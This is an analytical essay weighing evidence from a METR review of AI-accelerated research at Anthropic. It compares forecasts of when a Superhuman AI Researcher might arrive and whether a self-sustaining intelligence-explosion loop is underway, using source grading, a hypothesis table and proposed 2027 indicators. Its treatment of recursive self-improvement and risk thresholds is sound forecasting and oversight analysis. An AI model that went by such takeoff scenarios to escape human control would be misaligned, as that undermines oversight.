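The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within a week of METR's report. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) now forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

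Lifland and colleagues combine METR's doubling with its 80 percent guess and conclude that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This speed-up comes five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had estimated a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

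| Method | Date of SAR | Does AI speed up its own progress further? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 | No |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Yes |

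Three of these methods leave out any further feedback and still predict SAR by mid-2028. Someone can therefore accept an early date without believing in a self-sustaining loop. In this comparison, the loop makes SAR arrive some months earlier, but it matters much more for what happens after SAR.

The earliest date, February 2027, is also the least reliable. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every simulated future that didn't fit the new figure, which left the unusual ones. This is a sensible correction if their model had the wrong inputs, but if its structure was wrong, the remaining simulations may match the figure for reasons unrelated to what happened at Anthropic. The team looked for its mistake but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

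Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be boosting researchers' labor if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Because training compute also contributes to progress, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, the boost to labor has to be the square of the boost to algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

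Anthropic employees informally report a boost of about twelve, which fits well with a figure near ten. But in May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The employees' reports are therefore weak support for the figure.

Cotra's calculation also gives a reason to doubt a runaway loop. If it takes ten times the labor to make algorithms improve about three times as fast, then doubling the pace again would take four times as much labor, and more if the problems get harder. The loop keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds enough labor to meet that requirement. Cotra thinks this might happen, and warns that simply extending the trend points to superintelligence within a year.

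Cotra had already been too cautious once in 2026. In January, she expected AI to manage software tasks of about 24 hours by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought his forecast for superintelligence forward over the same autumn. Earlier in the year, he would have put it most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. His main argument, however, is based on how quickly models have improved at mathematics. They couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023,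 and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours.

Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work. Trying thousands of small ideas teaches mathematicians little, but it could make training much more efficient. This is a good answer to Ord, but it doesn't address the computing power needed to test those ideas. Testing a training method, unlike checking a proof, may tie up thousands of chips. If the experiments have to be large and AI produces many ideas, most of those ideas would have to wait to be tested.

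### Naam, Smith and diminishing returns

Five weeks before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam argued against an explosion in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

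On a simple reading, each improvement now leads to a further improvement a tenth to a fifth as large. An initial gain of 10 percent would then grow to between 11 and 12.5 percent and stop. The loop sustains itself only if each gain produces another at least as large. Naam's claim is therefore about the process, and he could be right even if people reach human-level AI next year by other means.

Naam also argued that AI research showed no sign of speeding up. METR's figures have since contradicted this, at least at Anthropic. His other arguments hold up better: AI still automates only short pieces of research, each gain in ability should bring a smaller gain in speed, and faster progress needs exponentially more money and computing power.

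Some people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion accept that AI progress has accelerated. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress is faster but each unit of it costs more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their evidence concerns spending and METR's concerns time, so both can be right. For example, a company that spends four times as much to move twice as fast is accelerating while getting diminishing returns on its spending.

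Noah Smith, an economics blogger, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and increasingly doubts that people should organize the safety debate around it. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not it "explodes into an actual god in 2027". That is a fair point about where the two paths lead, but the slower one gives people thirteen more years to write rules, test safety methods and notice mistakes, so anyone who cares about having that time has to ask how AI will get there.

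### A speed-up that happens only once

Anthropic may have sped up for a reason that won't recur. AI progress had already accelerated in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster around April of that year, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and turned to reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures. The exception was a test in which models had only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hadn't focused on.

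In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models accounted for the acceleration of 2024, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. The blogger suggests that both doublings may have the same explanation, with large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic later. If so, the second doubling was Anthropic catching up with a change OpenAI had already made, and the leading company's pace hasn't doubled twice.

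The explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together, but not its guess that AI causes most of the current speed-up. However, outsiders can't see the reasons for that guess.

OpenAI's loss may have a similar explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could have fixed a problem, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. The near-flat losses before 2026 support this account, which would explain a steep fall for a while. The fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

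Anthropic's own record may contain a jump as well as a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well, but a jump alone does not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could have believed that progress jumped and then returned to its old pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Including those models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

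### Grading evidence that outsiders can't read

METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. Readers can't see important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Intelligence analysts often have to use a report whose source they can't question. Many Western agencies grade such reports twice, with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A good source can pass on something false, and a poor one can be right. No one seems to have graded METR's findings this way, so these grades are an interpretation:

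| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores are rising about twice as fast | B2: usually reliable, probably true | METR publishes the estimate, and a similar break appears in public ECI scores |
| AI causes about 80 percent of the speed-up | B3: usually reliable, possibly true | METR calls it a guess and can't show its main reasons |
| The redacted measures themselves | B6: usually reliable, truth impossible to judge | Outsiders know only what kind of evidence they are |

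METR earns a B partly because it discloses facts that count against it. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also admits that criticizing redactions could cause it to lose future access. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR would need a longer record and more freedom to choose what to inspect to earn an A.

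Anthropic has no clear interest in making the speed-up sound larger or smaller, because rapid progress might attract investors but alarm regulators. In August it wrote in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In this case, the public wording made the speed-up sound smaller than the private evidence did.

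The threshold mattered because Anthropic had promised to treat a doubling caused by AI as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold in July, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. An outside analyst should therefore treat the 80 percent as an informed opinion and not assume that the redacted evidence proves it.

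The analyst should also count METR's report only once. Cotra and Patel cite it, and Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their new forecast. Their essays add new reasoning but very little new evidence about what happened inside Anthropic. Treating their three changes of mind as three more confirmations would repeat the agencies' mistake with Curveball's hundred reports, even though METR, unlike Curveball, has given no reason to doubt its honesty.

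### The evidence against four hypotheses

An ACH table can test dates and processes together. "Early" means that a SAR arrives by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development, and "late" means after that. In a "loop", progress keeps speeding up even without more staff or computing power. In a "one-off" speed-up, the pace rises to a new level and then stays there or falls back, whether AI tools or something else caused the rise.

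The cells hold illustrative probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis, and none comes from METR or the forecasters.

| Evidence | Early, loop | Early, one-off | Late, loop | Late, one-off | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores rise 1.9 times as fast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Date |
| OpenAI's loss falls 7.1 times as fast | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Date |
| METR credits AI with 80 percent of the speed-up | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Process |
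| The speed-up is only 1.4 times across all developers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Process |
| Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research, up from under 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Both |
| METR's staff find no AI-designed test useful | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Both |
| Probability afterward, from equal odds | 46% | 34% | 11% | 9% | |

The two accelerations are evidence about when takeoff comes, not what kind of change it is, because either process would produce them. A loop would make Anthropic's scores rise faster, and so would the late arrival of reinforcement learning. Either way, AI is closer to a SAR than people thought. The figure of 1.4 is mild evidence against a loop. Other leading companies also have capable AI tools, so a loop should be speeding them up too, but METR gives two other explanations for the figure.

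With these numbers, the chance of an early SAR rises from 50 to 80 percent, while the chance of a loop rises only from 50 to 57 percent. The autumn's news was therefore much stronger evidence about the timing of takeoff than about how it happens. Someone who read it as proof of an intelligence explosion would be treating evidence for an early date as evidence about the process.

The conclusion about the process also depends on METR's 80 percent, which outsiders cannot check. Without it, the chance of a loop falls to 40 percent, while the chance of an early SAR stays at 80 percent. METR examined data on AI use at Anthropic, so its figure may already reflect the rise in research led by Claude. If the analyst counts that rise only as evidence about the date, the chance of a loop falls from 57 to 47 percent.

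The date and the process can be estimated separately here partly because the analyst began with equal odds for all four hypotheses. Suppose she had instead thought that an early SAR and a loop go together, and had given 40 percent each to "early, loop" and "late, one-off" and 10 percent each to the others. The same evidence would then put an early SAR at 83 percent and a loop at 74 percent. Removing METR's 80 percent would lower these to 76 and 59 percent, because with those starting beliefs, evidence about the process alone also changes the estimate of the date.

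### Indicators for 2027

The sources give no thresholds for distinguishing a loop from a one-off speed-up, so the thresholds below are proposals. The last two columns estimate how likely each result is under each process.

| Indicator | Threshold | Loop | One-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with computing power held flat | Over six months with no added staff or computing power, algorithms improve at least 25 percent faster at the end than at the start | 0.6 | 0.1 |
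| Growth in Anthropic's scores | At least 45 AECI points a year in the second half of 2027 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Time between model generations | Three gaps in a row by the end of 2027, each at least 15 percent shorter than the last, with no smaller gains in ability | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| A second speed-up at OpenAI | Its best ECI scores rise at least 1.5 times as fast during 2027 as they have since 2024 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
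| Research without AI tools | Teams chosen at random lose at least half as much speed again as in the same test six months earlier | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The test with flat computing power is the most informative because it most closely matches the definition of a self-sustaining loop. A positive result would raise the chance of a loop from 57 percent to 89 percent, and a negative result would lower it to about 38 percent. No company is likely to freeze all its computing power for this test, but one could give a single research group a fixed allowance for six months and let METR observe. The group should not be able to borrow ideas from the rest of the company, which would still be buying chips.

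By dprkay's reading of the chart, AECI has risen about 29 points a year since the trend changed. That implies an old rate of about 15, so 45 points a year would be three times as fast. If growth stays near 29, the speed-up is real but isn't compounding. But the tests behind the index are running out of hard questions, so the score could slow down even if AI progress doesn't. METR would have to add harder tests before the deadline.

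The time between generations tests whether the loop is getting shorter, which Ord showed is essential for runaway growth. Evaluators should measure from the end of one training run to the end of the next, since companies can move release dates for business reasons. They should also leave out any gap that includes a deliberate pause, because otherwise a slowdown by a company that feared a loop could count as evidence against one.

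OpenAI's future scores would directly test nostalgebraist's explanation. The company already had its speed-up from reinforcement learning in 2024, so reinforcement learning can't cause another. If its scores accelerate again without a matching rise in computing power, AI-driven research becomes a much better explanation for both companies' speed-ups. If they don't, and Anthropic's progress settles at its new pace, the explanation that each company gets a single speed-up looks better.

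Taking away AI tools is the weakest of the five tests because it would show only how much researchers depend on AI. That dependence might grow even if progress had stopped accelerating, just as drivers can depend on navigation software that no longer improves.

Two other indicators would mainly help estimate the date. One is whether Claude leads more than half of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, which is roughly what the forecaster Benjamin Todd projects from the company's own data, according to Mowshowitz. The other is whether METR's staff would choose to use at least a quarter of the tests AI designs for them. If both happen by July 2027, a SAR by the end of 2028 becomes considerably more likely. But people could still be supplying the growth in computing power that keeps the research moving.
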